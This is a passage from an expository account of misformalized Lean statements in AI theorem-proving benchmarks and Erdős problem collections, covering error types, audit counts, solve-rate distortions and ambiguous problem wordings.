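The earlier version covers every N from 1 upwards. At N = 1, both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the answer to the question as written is no. Number theorists would take the problem to be about large N and would not think to say so. The corrected version states this condition with `∀ᶠ (N : ℕ) in Filter.atTop`, which means "for all sufficiently large N".

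### Stronger, weaker and vacuous statements

The practical effect of a misformalization depends on how the formal statement S relates to the intended problem P. The possible cases are:

| Relation of S to P | Typical cause | A proof of S shows | A disproof of S shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Faithful translation | P is true | P is false |
| Stronger: P follows from S | Missing hypothesis, or a range that is too wide | P is true | Nothing about P |
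| Weaker: S follows from P | Extra hypothesis, or a missing part of the conclusion | Nothing about whether all of P is true | P is false |
| Vacuous: nothing satisfies the hypotheses of S | Contradictory hypotheses | Nothing about P | No disproof exists |
| Unrelated: neither follows from the other | Several errors at once, or a different question | Nothing about P | Nothing about P |

The early formal statements of Erdős 1054, Erdős 944 and Green 58 were too strong, and all three were false for reasons unrelated to the intended problems. Anyone who relied on the check alone could have announced negative answers to all three problems.

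Leaving out part of the conclusion makes a formal statement weaker than intended and easier to prove, but leaving out a hypothesis makes it stronger and harder to prove, because the theorem then has to hold in more cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues put both in one category, omissions, and write that omissions leave a statement weaker and easier to prove, which is wrong for missing hypotheses.

Their main example of a missing hypothesis is an exercise from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook. Let T be a linear map from a finite-dimensional vector space V to a vector space W. The exercise is to find a subspace U of V that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T (the vectors that T sends to zero) and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, leaves out "finite-dimensional". The theorem is true without that hypothesis,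 although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it is needed. In any vector space V, the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, guarantees a subspace U that shares only zero with the null space and lets every vector v in V be written as the sum of a vector u in U and a vector in the null space. Then T(v) = T(u), so T maps U onto the whole range. The Lean statement is therefore stronger than the exercise, and a proof of it solves the exercise.

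The extra generality does matter in an example from Mohammad and Sheikh. A group homomorphism is a map between groups that respects their operations, and a standard theorem states that it is injective (it never sends two elements to the same place) if only the identity maps to the identity. A machine translation replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. The monoid version is false. The map that sends a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh nevertheless class the change as a difference of convention with no effect on what follows from the statement.

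Statements that are too weak cause less visible trouble, because a prover can succeed on them. Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO is to prove an inequality about the sides a, b and c of a triangle and to determine when equality occurs. Several versions of miniF2F contain only the inequality. A version by the company Harmonic calls the left side of the inequality d and has this conclusion:

```
0 ≤ d ∧ (d = 0 ↔ (a = b ∧ b = c))
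```

The added clause means that equality occurs exactly when the triangle is equilateral. A proof of the shorter version is correct but covers only half the problem. Some people split problems this way deliberately. Google's IMO benchmark allows the parts of a problem to be stated as separate theorems so that a prover can earn partial credit, but it keeps the full theorem alongside them.

A vacuous statement can look normal. One problem in FormalMath is about a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides a_n. The sequence begins 2, 2, 6, 12, and proving the divisibility takes a nontrivial argument.

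```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n
```

Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the Lean version allows n to be 0. Every whole number divides 0, so 0 has no finite list of divisors, and Mathlib defines `Nat.divisors 0` as the empty set. The sum over an empty set is 0, but 2⁰ is 1, so the hypothesis `ha` includes the equation 0 = 1, and no sequence satisfies it. This contradiction gives a short proof that n divides a_n, but the same proof would also show that every a_n is 7.

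They found another vacuous statement in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite word of a's and b's that repeats with minimal period N. The translator expressed "minimal" as the condition that no number smaller than N is a period. But shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word, and no word meets the condition. The maintainers have since corrected the statement.

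CombiBench also contained a statement with two errors, one that made it false and one that made it easier to prove. The problem, from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, is to show that if 997 points are marked in a plane and the midpoint of every pair is coloured red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version allowed the points to coincide, and 997 copies of one point have only one midpoint, so the statement was false. It also paired each point with itself, which turned every original point red. If the translator had corrected only the first error, the statement would have become true but slightly too weak. For 997 evenly spaced points on a line, the correct number of red points is exactly 1,991, but the Lean count would have been 1,993. A successful proof would not have revealed the remaining error.

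A single faulty definition can make some theorems in a file weaker than intended and others stronger. The faulty definition of polynomial growth, for example, is too narrow. It weakens theorems that assume polynomial growth, because fewer groups satisfy the assumption, and strengthens theorems that conclude it.

The table describes what people can infer just from Lean accepting a proof, but reading the proof can tell them more. Boris Alexeev used Harmonic's AI prover, Aristotle, on the Lean version of Erdős problem 124, which contained an unintended extra hypothesis. According to *Formal Conjectures*, Aristotle's proof never used the hypothesis, so it also proved the statement without that hypothesis. Likewise, a counterexample to a statement that is too strong also refutes the intended problem if it happens to satisfy the missing hypothesis.

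Words like "stronger" and "equivalent" don't distinguish between proved statements, because any two theorems are provably equivalent. One can ignore the first and prove the second directly. Mohammad and Sheikh define a formal statement as faithful, roughly, if Lean's logic can prove it equivalent to the versions that competent mathematicians would accept. By that definition, `evt_C` is a faithful version of the extreme value theorem, since both are theorems. Their software limits each search for an implication to 30 seconds, which avoids this difficulty only if the theorem is too hard to prove, or to look up in Mathlib, in that time. A useful comparison must require that P follow from S by an argument that really uses S. The difficulty rarely arises for an open problem, because nobody knows how to prove P directly.

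Their method reflects the two directions of error, since it tests both what follows from S and what S follows from. A statement that is too strong would pass a test of consequences alone, because it has all the consequences of the intended one and more. A statement that is too weak would pass a test in the other direction alone.

### Problems that ask for an answer

A formal statement that leaves the answer for the solver to fill in can have kinds of errors that an ordinary theorem cannot.

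One of them concerns types. In the statement `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, Lean decides which kind of number the left side contains only after looking at both sides. A solver can therefore fill the gap with either the rational number 1 or the natural number 0, and both equations are true. The choice of answer changes the question. *Formal Conjectures* prevents this by declaring the answer separately, with its type:

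```
def foo.answer : ℚ := sorry

theorem foo : 1 / 2 * 2 = foo.answer := by
  sorry
```

The declaration fixes the left side as a calculation with rational numbers before anyone supplies an answer.

For yes-or-no questions, the collection used to put `↔ answer(sorry)` after the claim, as in the examples above. This made it easy to put a quantifier in the wrong place. Erdős problem 274 is the question of whether some group can be split into two or more cosets, all of different sizes. The early Lean version, which also misused `Partition`, introduced the group G at the start of the theorem, so a single answer had to be right for every group with more than one element. A group with two elements has no such splitting, so True could never be correct. If some other group does have one, False would also be wrong, and the theorem would have been unprovable with either answer. The maintainers now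 state the claim directly, and a solver proves either the claim or its negation.

That change also rules out answers that merely restate a yes-or-no question, the trick that Carneiro raised for Problem 1 of the 2024 IMO. The Lean FRO, the non-profit organization that develops Lean, gives an example in the documentation for *Comparator*, the tool that compares a solution file with its challenge file:

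```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry

theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

A solver can define `ChallengeSolution` as `RiemannHypothesis` instead of True or False, and Lean accepts a one-word proof. *Comparator* would confirm that the definition's name and type match and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

Declaring a type doesn't help here, even if the answer is a number. For a problem about the smallest n with some property P, *Formal Conjectures* gives this pattern:

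```
def smallest_n.answer : ℕ := sorry

theorem smallest_n : IsLeast {n : ℕ | P n} smallest_n.answer := by
  sorry
```

A solver could fill the first gap with `sInf {n : ℕ | P n}`, Mathlib's expression for the smallest n with the property. The solver would then only have to prove that at least one such n exists, which may be far easier than finding the smallest.

Lean can't rule out such answers by a further condition on the number or set itself. If 42 is the smallest n, then 42 and `sInf {n : ℕ | P n}` are the same number, and whatever Lean can prove about one it can prove about the other. The two answers differ in how they are written and in what a reader learns from them. A program could check that the answer is written in digits, which would work for many numerical problems. Such a rule would be much harder to write for sets, functions and formulas, where a good answer can take many forms.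 The documentation for *Comparator* therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a solver fills in a definition. The guide to the *Formal Conjectures* repository treats whether an answer is mathematically meaningful as outside the project's scope.

Sometimes people can avoid the gap altogether. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colours that can cover the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to three possible numbers, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, replaces the question with three conjectures, one for each number, in its benchmark of Erdős problems. Each conjecture is either true or false, and a solver has to supply only a proof. This would not work for a problem like the one AlphaProof solved in 2024, where the answer was an unknown set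 of real numbers.

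## How many formal statements turn out to be wrong

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* found the 291 errors one at a time in a growing collection, so the total does not show what share of formal statements is wrong. To estimate that share, someone has to compare each statement in a fixed set with its source. Researchers have mostly done this for benchmarks, the problem sets that developers use to test AI provers.

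### Two benchmarks, counted several ways

The 2021 benchmark miniF2F contains 488 competition problems, each in English and in Lean. For *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked every problem by hand and found that the two versions didn't match in more than half. They corrected over 300 Lean statements. Only 16 problems were impossible to prove as stated, for reasons such as a missing bracket or the wrong Mathlib function. Many of the others were too easy, because the Lean version left out part of the problem, added a helpful assumption or covered only some of the numbers it should have.

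Liu and colleagues also had two experts review each problem in miniF2F, but they repaired only about 15 errors of meaning. Much of the difference is presumably a matter of definition, since they treated statements that reveal the answer as a separate issue, and there are far more of those.

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, compared the IMO problems in miniF2F with the versions in their own benchmark and found at least three faulty ones. Two are the 1983 triangle problem and the 1962 inequality mentioned earlier. The other is Problem 6 from 1981, which defines a function f on pairs of natural numbers by three rules and asks for f(4, 1981). The answer is a tower of 1,984 twos, minus 3. The version in miniF2F asks only for a proof that, for every y,

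f(4, y + 1) = 2^(f(4, y) + 3) − 3.

Lin and colleagues write that this can make the proof substantially easier. That may be a little strong, since proving the formula is most of the work. The original problem then needs only the starting value f(4, 0) = 13 and a routine induction. But the formal statement is still weaker than the problem, and a strict auditor would count it as wrong.

Counts of wrong statements vary even more for ProofNet, the benchmark of undergraduate exercises. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, found mistakes in 118 of its 371 Lean 4 statements (31.8%). *Ground False* (An, Min and colleagues, 2026) found 204 of 367 wrong (56%). Of these, 104 were mathematically false and 100 were unfaithful without being false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on ProofNet and could certify only five faults.

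| Benchmark | Auditors | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | Liu and colleagues | Errors of meaning | About 15 |
| miniF2F | Ospanov and colleagues | Unprovable problems | 16 |
| miniF2F | Ospanov and colleagues | Lean statements they corrected for any reason | Over 300 |
| ProofNet | Ammanamanchi and colleagues | Faults that software could certify | 5 |
| ProofNet | *Ground False* | False statements | 104 |
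| ProofNet | Poiroux and colleagues | Formalization mistakes | 118 |
| ProofNet | *Ground False* | All unfaithful statements | 204 |

A certified fault is beyond dispute, but the checkers catch only simple faults, such as a theorem that can be disproved with a few small numbers. They certified about one fault for every twenty false statements that the *Ground False* audit found using Lean, a language model and human reviewers.

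The rise from 118 to 204 is harder to interpret, because the later auditors may have looked more carefully or applied a stricter standard. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, describe a ProofNet statement on which two groups of experts disagreed. The exercise comes from Axler's linear algebra textbook, which explains early on that its vector spaces are over the real or the complex numbers, but the formal statement covers only the complex numbers. The people who built ProofNet accepted it, and the later annotators rejected it. Someone who saw only the exercise would have had no reason to object.

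### Why the counts are lower bounds

When people check statements again, they usually find more errors. In April 2025, researchers were still reporting new errors in miniF2F, four years after its release, according to *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025). Ospanov and colleagues then released two corrected versions, which they described as fully verified. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers certified eight faults in each, including three counterexamples.

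Human judgements of faithfulness have also become harsher on review. In *Fyan* (2026), a second check of 300 statements changed 56 labels from consistent with the English source to inconsistent, and none the other way. However, the new criterion was strict, allowing a difference only if a reader could see at a glance that it didn't affect the meaning. A similar review in *SemantEq* (2026) of machine translations of ProofNet problems changed 102 labels from equivalent to non-equivalent. It covered only pairs that people had labelled equivalent, so no labels could change the other way.

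A check can also find one defect in a statement and miss others. Feng and colleagues tested eight language models on statements in which experts had marked every defect. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, identified all the defects in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects.

So an audit gives a lower bound on the errors that fit its own definition. Audits with different definitions can't be compared in this way, and some large totals are not error counts. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report 4,833 findings from 13 versions of five benchmarks, which together contain about 10,000 problems. A finding may be only a division where the software could not prove that the divisor is nonzero, which is often harmless. The 4,833 findings also include those from seven overlapping versions of miniF2F.

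Half of the 398 certified faults concern the use of axioms in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems. If a file states a theorem as an axiom, a prover can simply cite it. That ruins the test, but the statement itself may be faithful. In FormalMath, the largest of the five benchmarks, the checkers certified 141 faults among 5,560 problems, or about 2.5%.

In May 2025, Jason Rute complained in the Zulip Chat Archive that ProverBench contained false and vacuously true problems, and that this happened with every new benchmark. An informal estimate elsewhere in the archive is that, in benchmarks without proofs, 10–20% of statements are trivially true or trivially false because of mistakes. That estimate now looks too low, at least for ProofNet.

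### Careful statements and bulk statements

Most benchmark builders wrote hundreds of statements, and nobody planned to rely on any particular one. An expert who formalizes a single important theorem may make fewer mistakes. The closest evidence comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). Over ten months, the team wrote formal statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers in this leading journal. The team, which included mathematicians from several fields with Lean experience, reviewed each statement in depth. The researchers then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol to look for misformalizations.

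The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements, or 22%. For another seven, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. They found nothing of mathematical significance in the other 32.

An error rate of 22% after expert review is high, especially because the team had started with papers whose results were easiest to state in Lean. But the team fixed the mistakes before releasing the statements in August 2026, and nobody had reported another by October, when the paper came out. AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 statements by then. The proofs show that those 40 are true, but some could still be weaker than intended.

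The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* audited a fixed set of 100 statements and found 14 unfaithful ones, which they call a lower bound:

| Effect of the error | Statements |
|---|---|
| Small change of meaning, with the problem at least as hard as before | 7 |
| Unprovable as stated | 4 |
| Weaker than the intended claim | 3 |

The 14% figure may understate the error rate for research problems, because 43 of the 100 statements were supporting statements, such as basic tests of a definition. About 98% of such supporting statements in the collection already have proofs, so those cannot be false. If all 14 errors were among the other 57 statements, the error rate there would be 25%, close to what Browning and colleagues found.

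There is less evidence about PutnamBench, which contains over 600 problems from the Putnam competition. *Maestro* reports disproofs of two of its statements, including the one with `f 1/2`. That is about 0.3%, but it counts only false statements that one AI system refuted. A statement that was too weak would have added to the system's score. The same system disproved six statements in FATE-X, an algebra benchmark, and eleven in NTP4VC, a software verification benchmark.

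*Ground False* applied its method to six benchmarks besides ProofNet and found that between 4.8% and 60.0% of the statements in each were unfaithful. It attributes the differences mainly to how people selected and reviewed the statements.

Statements that machines translate in bulk can be wrong even more often. Lin and colleagues report that people checked a sample of unsolved problems from Goedel-Pset-v1, a large training set, and found over 80% incorrectly formalized. That figure can't be applied to the whole set, because a prover solves many of the sound problems, while false statements remain unsolved.

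Looking only at solved problems avoids that bias but introduces another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examines 314 machine-written statements that a prover had proved, and estimates that only about 43% were faithful. For a problem whose answer was 129, for example, one formal statement was:

```
∃ n, n > 125 ∧ n = 129
```

This asserts that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129, which is true but leaves out the condition in the problem. The 43% is a rough estimate because one person checked 45 examples, with only six from each of the two largest categories of proved statement.

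### From the English problem to an accepted proof

Ospanov and colleagues also tested AI systems that start from the English wording, as a contestant would. One model translates the problem into Lean, another tries to prove the result, and people compare the proved theorem with the original problem. The measured success rate was about 35%. The rate expected from published scores was about 69%, which is the product of the best translator's reported accuracy on miniF2F (about 97%) and the share of the Lean problems that a leading prover had solved (70.8%).

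Part of the gap came from how people had measured translation. The 97% came from using a language model as the judge. On the test problems, the automatic judge gave one translator, Herald, a score of 97.5%, while human experts gave it 62.7%. The prover's score was also misleading, because it came from Lean statements that were often easier than the problems they were supposed to express.

The strongest pair of models in the study gave these results on the 244 test problems:

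| Version of miniF2F | Any accepted proof counts | Proofs of greatly simplified problems do not count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Corrected | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Corrected, with competition wording | 65.6% | 61.5% |

On the original version, Lean accepted proofs for 189 problems, but only 120 of those proofs counted under the stricter rule. The rest, more than a third, proved something much easier than the competition problem. Lean accepted slightly fewer proofs on the corrected version, but many more of them counted.

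The abstract reports a rise from 40% to 70%, but the 40% matches the result for a different prover. With the same pair of models, the rise is from 49.2% to 69.7%. To get these figures, experts chose the first faithful translation from up to 128 attempts at each problem, so a fully automatic system would probably have done worse.

### How errors change a solve rate

An unprovable statement lowers a prover's score, and a weakened one tends to raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues showed the first effect on 20 problems with certified faults. Two provers solved none of the original versions, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. The researchers also found that repairing weakened statements in ProofNet lowered the scores of the provers they tested.

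The two effects can cancel. Suppose a prover can prove 50% of faithful statements and 90% of weakened ones. On a benchmark with 80 faithful statements and 20 weakened ones, it proves 40 + 18 = 58. If the 20 weakened statements were as hard as the rest once repaired, its score would be 50%, so the reported rate is eight points too high. Now suppose that 16 of the 80 faithful statements are also replaced by unprovable ones:

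| Kind of statement | Number | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 64 | 32 |
| Weakened | 20 | 18 |
| Unprovable | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The reported solve rate is now 50%, exactly what the prover would score on a perfect benchmark, although 36 of the 100 statements are wrong. In general, if w is the share of weakened statements, u the share of unprovable ones, and p and q the prover's success rates on faithful and weakened statements, the reported rate differs from p by

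w(q − p) − up.

In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.

The errors have little effect on the score for the 100 audited statements in *Formal Conjectures*. Claude Opus 5, using Lean as a tool, proved 68 of them. Its corrected score would be 65 at worst, if the 68 include all three weakened statements and it failed to prove the repaired versions. The score would be 72 at best, if it lost none of the 68 and also proved all four unprovable statements after repair. The maintainers conclude that the known errors have minimal impact on their results, which seems right for the overall scores.

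But an accurate solve rate does not make each proof trustworthy. In the table above, only 20% of the statements are weakened, yet they account for 18 of the 50 accepted proofs, or 36%, because they are easier to prove.

Errors in formal statements matter most for open problems, where a prover rarely succeeds on a faithful statement. If 30 of 1,000 formal conjectures are weakened and the rest are faithful, a prover that succeeds on 1% of the faithful ones and half of the weakened ones produces about 10 proofs of intended conjectures and 15 proofs of weakened ones. Weakened statements are then 3% of the conjectures but about 60% of the apparent discoveries. If the prover also succeeded on half of the faithful statements, weakened ones would account for only 3% of its proofs.

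## When the problem's own wording is ambiguous or mistaken

In most of the errors counted so far, the English was right and the Lean departed from it. But even an exact translation can miss the intended problem if the English is ambiguous or wrong. Only 16 of the 291 corrected errors in *Formal Conjectures* began in the source, and another 23 came from conventions that the source left unstated. These errors are hard to find because comparing the Lean with the text doesn't reveal them, and fixing them requires working out what the author meant.

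Erdős's problems are especially prone to ambiguous or mistaken wording. He sometimes put the same question in different words in different papers, and he died in 1996, so nobody can ask him which version he had in mind. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that now catalogues more than 1,200 of the problems.

### Three questions with accidental answers

Erdős problem 728 is about factorials (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). As the source had it, the question was whether, for all positive constants ε and C, there are positive whole numbers a, b and n that meet three conditions:

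- Both a and b are greater than εn.
- The product a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!.
- The sum a + b is greater than n + C log n.

The first Lean version followed this text, and taking n = 1 answers it. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so C drops out and the last condition only requires a + b to be more than 1. Let a = m and b = m + 1 for some m larger than ε. Then m!(m + 1)! has to divide (2m)!, and it always does, because the quotient is a Catalan number, which is always whole. With m = 3, for example, the quotient is 720 / (6 × 24) = 5.

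The corrected version adds an upper bound. For every constant C′ greater than C, there must be a solution in which a + b is also less than n + C′ log n, so the sum falls in a narrow window just above n. This window is empty at n = 1. The corrected version also covers only sufficiently small positive ε, a limit the upper bound makes necessary. If ε were more than ½, a + b would be more than 2εn, which is above the window once n is large.

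*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives an ordinary mathematical account of the machine's proof. Kevin Barreto operated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle, Harmonic's prover. Their first proof settled a version whose relation to Erdős's intention was unclear, and a further run settled the version with the window. Sothanaphan describes 728 as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. That description depends on the repaired question, because a proof that stopped at n = 1 would have been valid but would not have resolved the problem.

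The wording of Problem 918 is mistaken because it requires certain chromatic numbers to equal ℵ₀. The three smallest infinite sizes are ℵ₀ (the size of the set of natural numbers), ℵ₁ and ℵ₂, and a graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give neighbouring vertices different colours. The problem asks whether there is a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number exactly ℵ₀. People commenting on the website noticed that no such graph exists, because any ℵ₁ of its vertices, with all the edges between them left out, form a subgraph that needs only one colour.

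AlphaProof found that the question still has a trivial solution when restricted to induced subgraphs, which keep every edge between the chosen vertices. If ℵ₀ colours are enough for ℵ₁ vertices, some colour appears on ℵ₁ of them, because a union of ℵ₀ countable sets is countable. No two vertices of that colour are neighbours, so they form an induced subgraph that needs only one colour.

Erdős had published the question twice, with "≤ ℵ₀" in his 1968 paper with András Hajnal and without it in his 1969 paper. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* therefore restored the inequality in both the English and Lean statements. With the inequality restored, it no longer matters whether the subgraphs are induced, since removing edges never increases the number of colours needed. The repaired question is still open.

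Problem 978 took several attempts. It concerns an irreducible polynomial f of degree k with whole-number coefficients (irreducible means that it is not a product of simpler polynomials), and the wording was "Are there infinitely many n for which f(n) is (k-2)-power-free?" A number is (k − 2)-power-free if no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it. If k is 3, this means that no prime divides f(n) at all, so f(n) must be 1 or −1, which happens for only finitely many n. Larger degrees can fail as well. Take

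f(n) = n⁵ − 5n³ + 4n + 8.

The first three terms equal (n − 2)(n − 1)n(n + 1)(n + 2), a product of five consecutive integers, which is always divisible by 8. So 8 = 2³ divides every value of f, and no value is 3-power-free. After failed attempts to formalize the question, three conditions were added to it: k is greater than 3, k is not a power of two, and no (k − 2)th power of a prime divides every value of f.

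In all three cases the English changed as well as the Lean. The maintainers pass such corrections on to Bloom, who regularly adjusts the wording on the website.

### Erdős 124 and its two versions

The wording of problem 124 has no obvious mistake. The problem concerns sets of bases, each at least 3, for which the sum of 1/(d − 1) over all bases d is at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether, for every such set, one can write every sufficiently large whole number as a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

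The answer depends heavily on whether 3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰, which all equal 1, count as powers. In a 1996 paper, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li excluded them. Their version allows only exponents of at least some fixed k ≥ 1 and requires that the bases have no common factor greater than 1. In two problem collections from 1997, Erdős, writing alone, asked the question without the restriction.

Without the restriction, there is a short proof. List all the powers in increasing order, beginning 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 for the bases above, and use them one at a time. Suppose the powers used so far can make every number from 0 to their total, T, and the next power is x. Adding x to each of those sums makes every number from x to T + x, so if x is at most T + 1, every number from 0 to T + x can be made. For each base d, the powers already used include all those smaller than x, which add up to at least (x −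 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, these add up to at least x − 1, so T is large enough. Just before 16, for instance, the total is 26.

Without the three 1s, the argument fails because the totals fall slightly short. With bases 3, 4 and 7, one can no longer make 5, 6 or 8. Determining whether such gaps eventually stop is much harder.

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle the Lean statement from *Formal Conjectures*. It expressed the 1997 version, with the accidental extra hypothesis, which the proof turned out not to need. Aristotle returned a proof within hours. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a forum thread that Nguyễn started in 2025, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for somebody who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the statement was right, before everyone got excited.

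Bloom replied that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one source. He also called the problem very easy, comparable to a competition problem, and thought the proof had no bearing on the 1996 version. Bloom considered two explanations, and the published record doesn't show which is right. Erdős may have known the easy argument, had the harder version in mind, and miswritten the question in 1997. Or he may have missed the easy argument, and Bloom took its absence from the 1996 paper as weak evidence that he had.

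In the same thread, Joseph Myers drew the more general lesson that problems do not divide neatly into solved and unsolved. Some "open" problems follow almost at once from a known result, some have had a solution in print for decades, and some have a literal wording that is far easier than the intended question. An Erdős problem's age is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty. For a later benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) used Bloom's judgement of interest and difficulty to choose 68 of 652 open problems. It gave five AI systems $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

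### AlphaProof Nexus and the word "density"

In AlphaProof Nexus, a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, drafts a Lean proof with gaps, and AlphaProof tries to fill them. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran it on all 353 open Erdős statements then in *Formal Conjectures*. It settled nine, for a few hundred dollars each, and after each success experts on the team compared the Lean with the original conjecture.

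The nine statements come from seven numbered Erdős problems, since Problems 12 and 741 each supplied two. Problems 138 and 26 are included only as variants of the main question, and Erdős never posed the variant of 26. The team changed the wording of two other statements, 125 and the first part of 741, after the system had found a proof.

Both changes concerned the word "density", which is meant to express what share of the whole numbers a set contains. For the even numbers, the share among 1, 2, ..., N settles down to ½ as N grows. For other sets it never settles. Take the numbers with an odd number of binary digits, which are 1, then 4 to 7, then 16 to 31, and so on. Their share rises during each run and falls during each gap, for ever. Mathematicians have three notions of density that treat such a set differently:

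| Reading | What it measures | Numbers with an odd number of binary digits |
|---|---|---|
| Natural density | The value the share settles on | Does not exist |
| Upper density | The highest level the share keeps coming back to | 2/3 |
| Lower density | The lowest level the share keeps coming back to | 1/3 |

In the first part of problem 741, A is a set of whole numbers and A + A is the set of all sums of two members of A. If A + A has positive density, can one always split A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density? Reading "density" as upper rather than lower density weakens both the assumption and the conclusion, so neither version implies the other.

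Under the upper reading, the answer is yes. The idea is to cut the number line into stretches, each enormously longer than everything before it, and put the members of A from alternate stretches into A₁ and A₂. If the stretches end at well-chosen points, then A₁ alone produces a fixed share of all the numbers up to the end of each of its stretches, and A₂ does the same for its own. A full proof has to treat sparse and dense sets A separately, as the machine's proof did.

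Upper density requires only these recurring peaks. While elements are being assigned to A₂, though, A₁ + A₁ gains almost nothing and its share falls towards 0. The split therefore gives A₁ + A₁ a lower density of 0, so it does not work under the other two readings.

The system first proved a result in which "density" meant natural density. The team then decided that upper density was the right reading and amended the question, and the system settled that version as well. Neither result implies the version for lower density.

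In problem 125, the amendment made the result stronger. Let A be the set of sums of distinct powers of 3, and B the same for powers of 4. The problem asks whether A + B has positive density. Up to N, A has roughly N^0.63 members and B roughly N^0.5, which gives about N^1.13 pairs, more than enough to cover a fixed share of the numbers up to N if the sums were well spread out. If "density" is read as natural density, the answer "no" could be justified just by showing that this share does not converge as N grows, which would be disappointing. The system proved that the lower density is 0, so the share gets arbitrarily close to 0 for arbitrarily large N. This also rules out a positive natural density, but not a positive upper density.

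A strict count would exclude both variants and both reworded statements, leaving five statements from four numbered problems: 12, 152, 741 (the second part only) and 846. That seems too strict for 125, where the amended theorem also answers the question under the earlier reading, but a headline figure of nine solved Erdős problems is too high.

The second part of 741 also shows how easily a word can be left out of an English statement. According to the summary in the table of results by Tsoukalas and colleagues, some set A has A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ "having bounded gaps" however one splits A into A₁ and A₂. Formalizing this as printed would produce a false statement, because if A₁ contains a single number, then so does A₁ + A₁, which therefore doesn't have bounded gaps. The theorem is presumably that the two sets can never *both* have bounded gaps.

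Doubts about a problem's wording are much easier to resolve when its author is alive. Problem 57 on Ben Green's list asks whether two families of functions on a group coincide. AlphaProof Nexus solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones, which checking the proof could not have revealed. The system could not immediately settle that version. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample on a group with three elements. The researchers wrote a formal statement that this example refutes the conjecture, and the system proved it.

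### The Navier–Stokes problem as written

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid with viscosity (internal friction) moves. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer to whether smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. Charles Fefferman wrote the official problem. In its current form, Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

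| Alternative | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every permitted starting flow leads to a smooth solution for all time |
| B | Periodic | None | The same |
| C | Unbounded | Any smooth force that dies away | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts for all time |
| D | Periodic | Any smooth force that dies away over time | The same |

"Periodic" means that the flow repeats in every direction, like a wallpaper pattern. In unbounded space, the solution must also have bounded energy.

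Statements A and C could both be true, because A covers only fluids with no force on them, while C allows a force. A fluid that broke down only under a force would prove C without refuting A. A breakdown with no force would refute A and also prove C, because zero is a permitted force. Fefferman says the four statements are meant to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem."

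On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), separate groups of AI agents worked on the versions that would prove smoothness and the versions that would disprove it. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents, reached a proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean.

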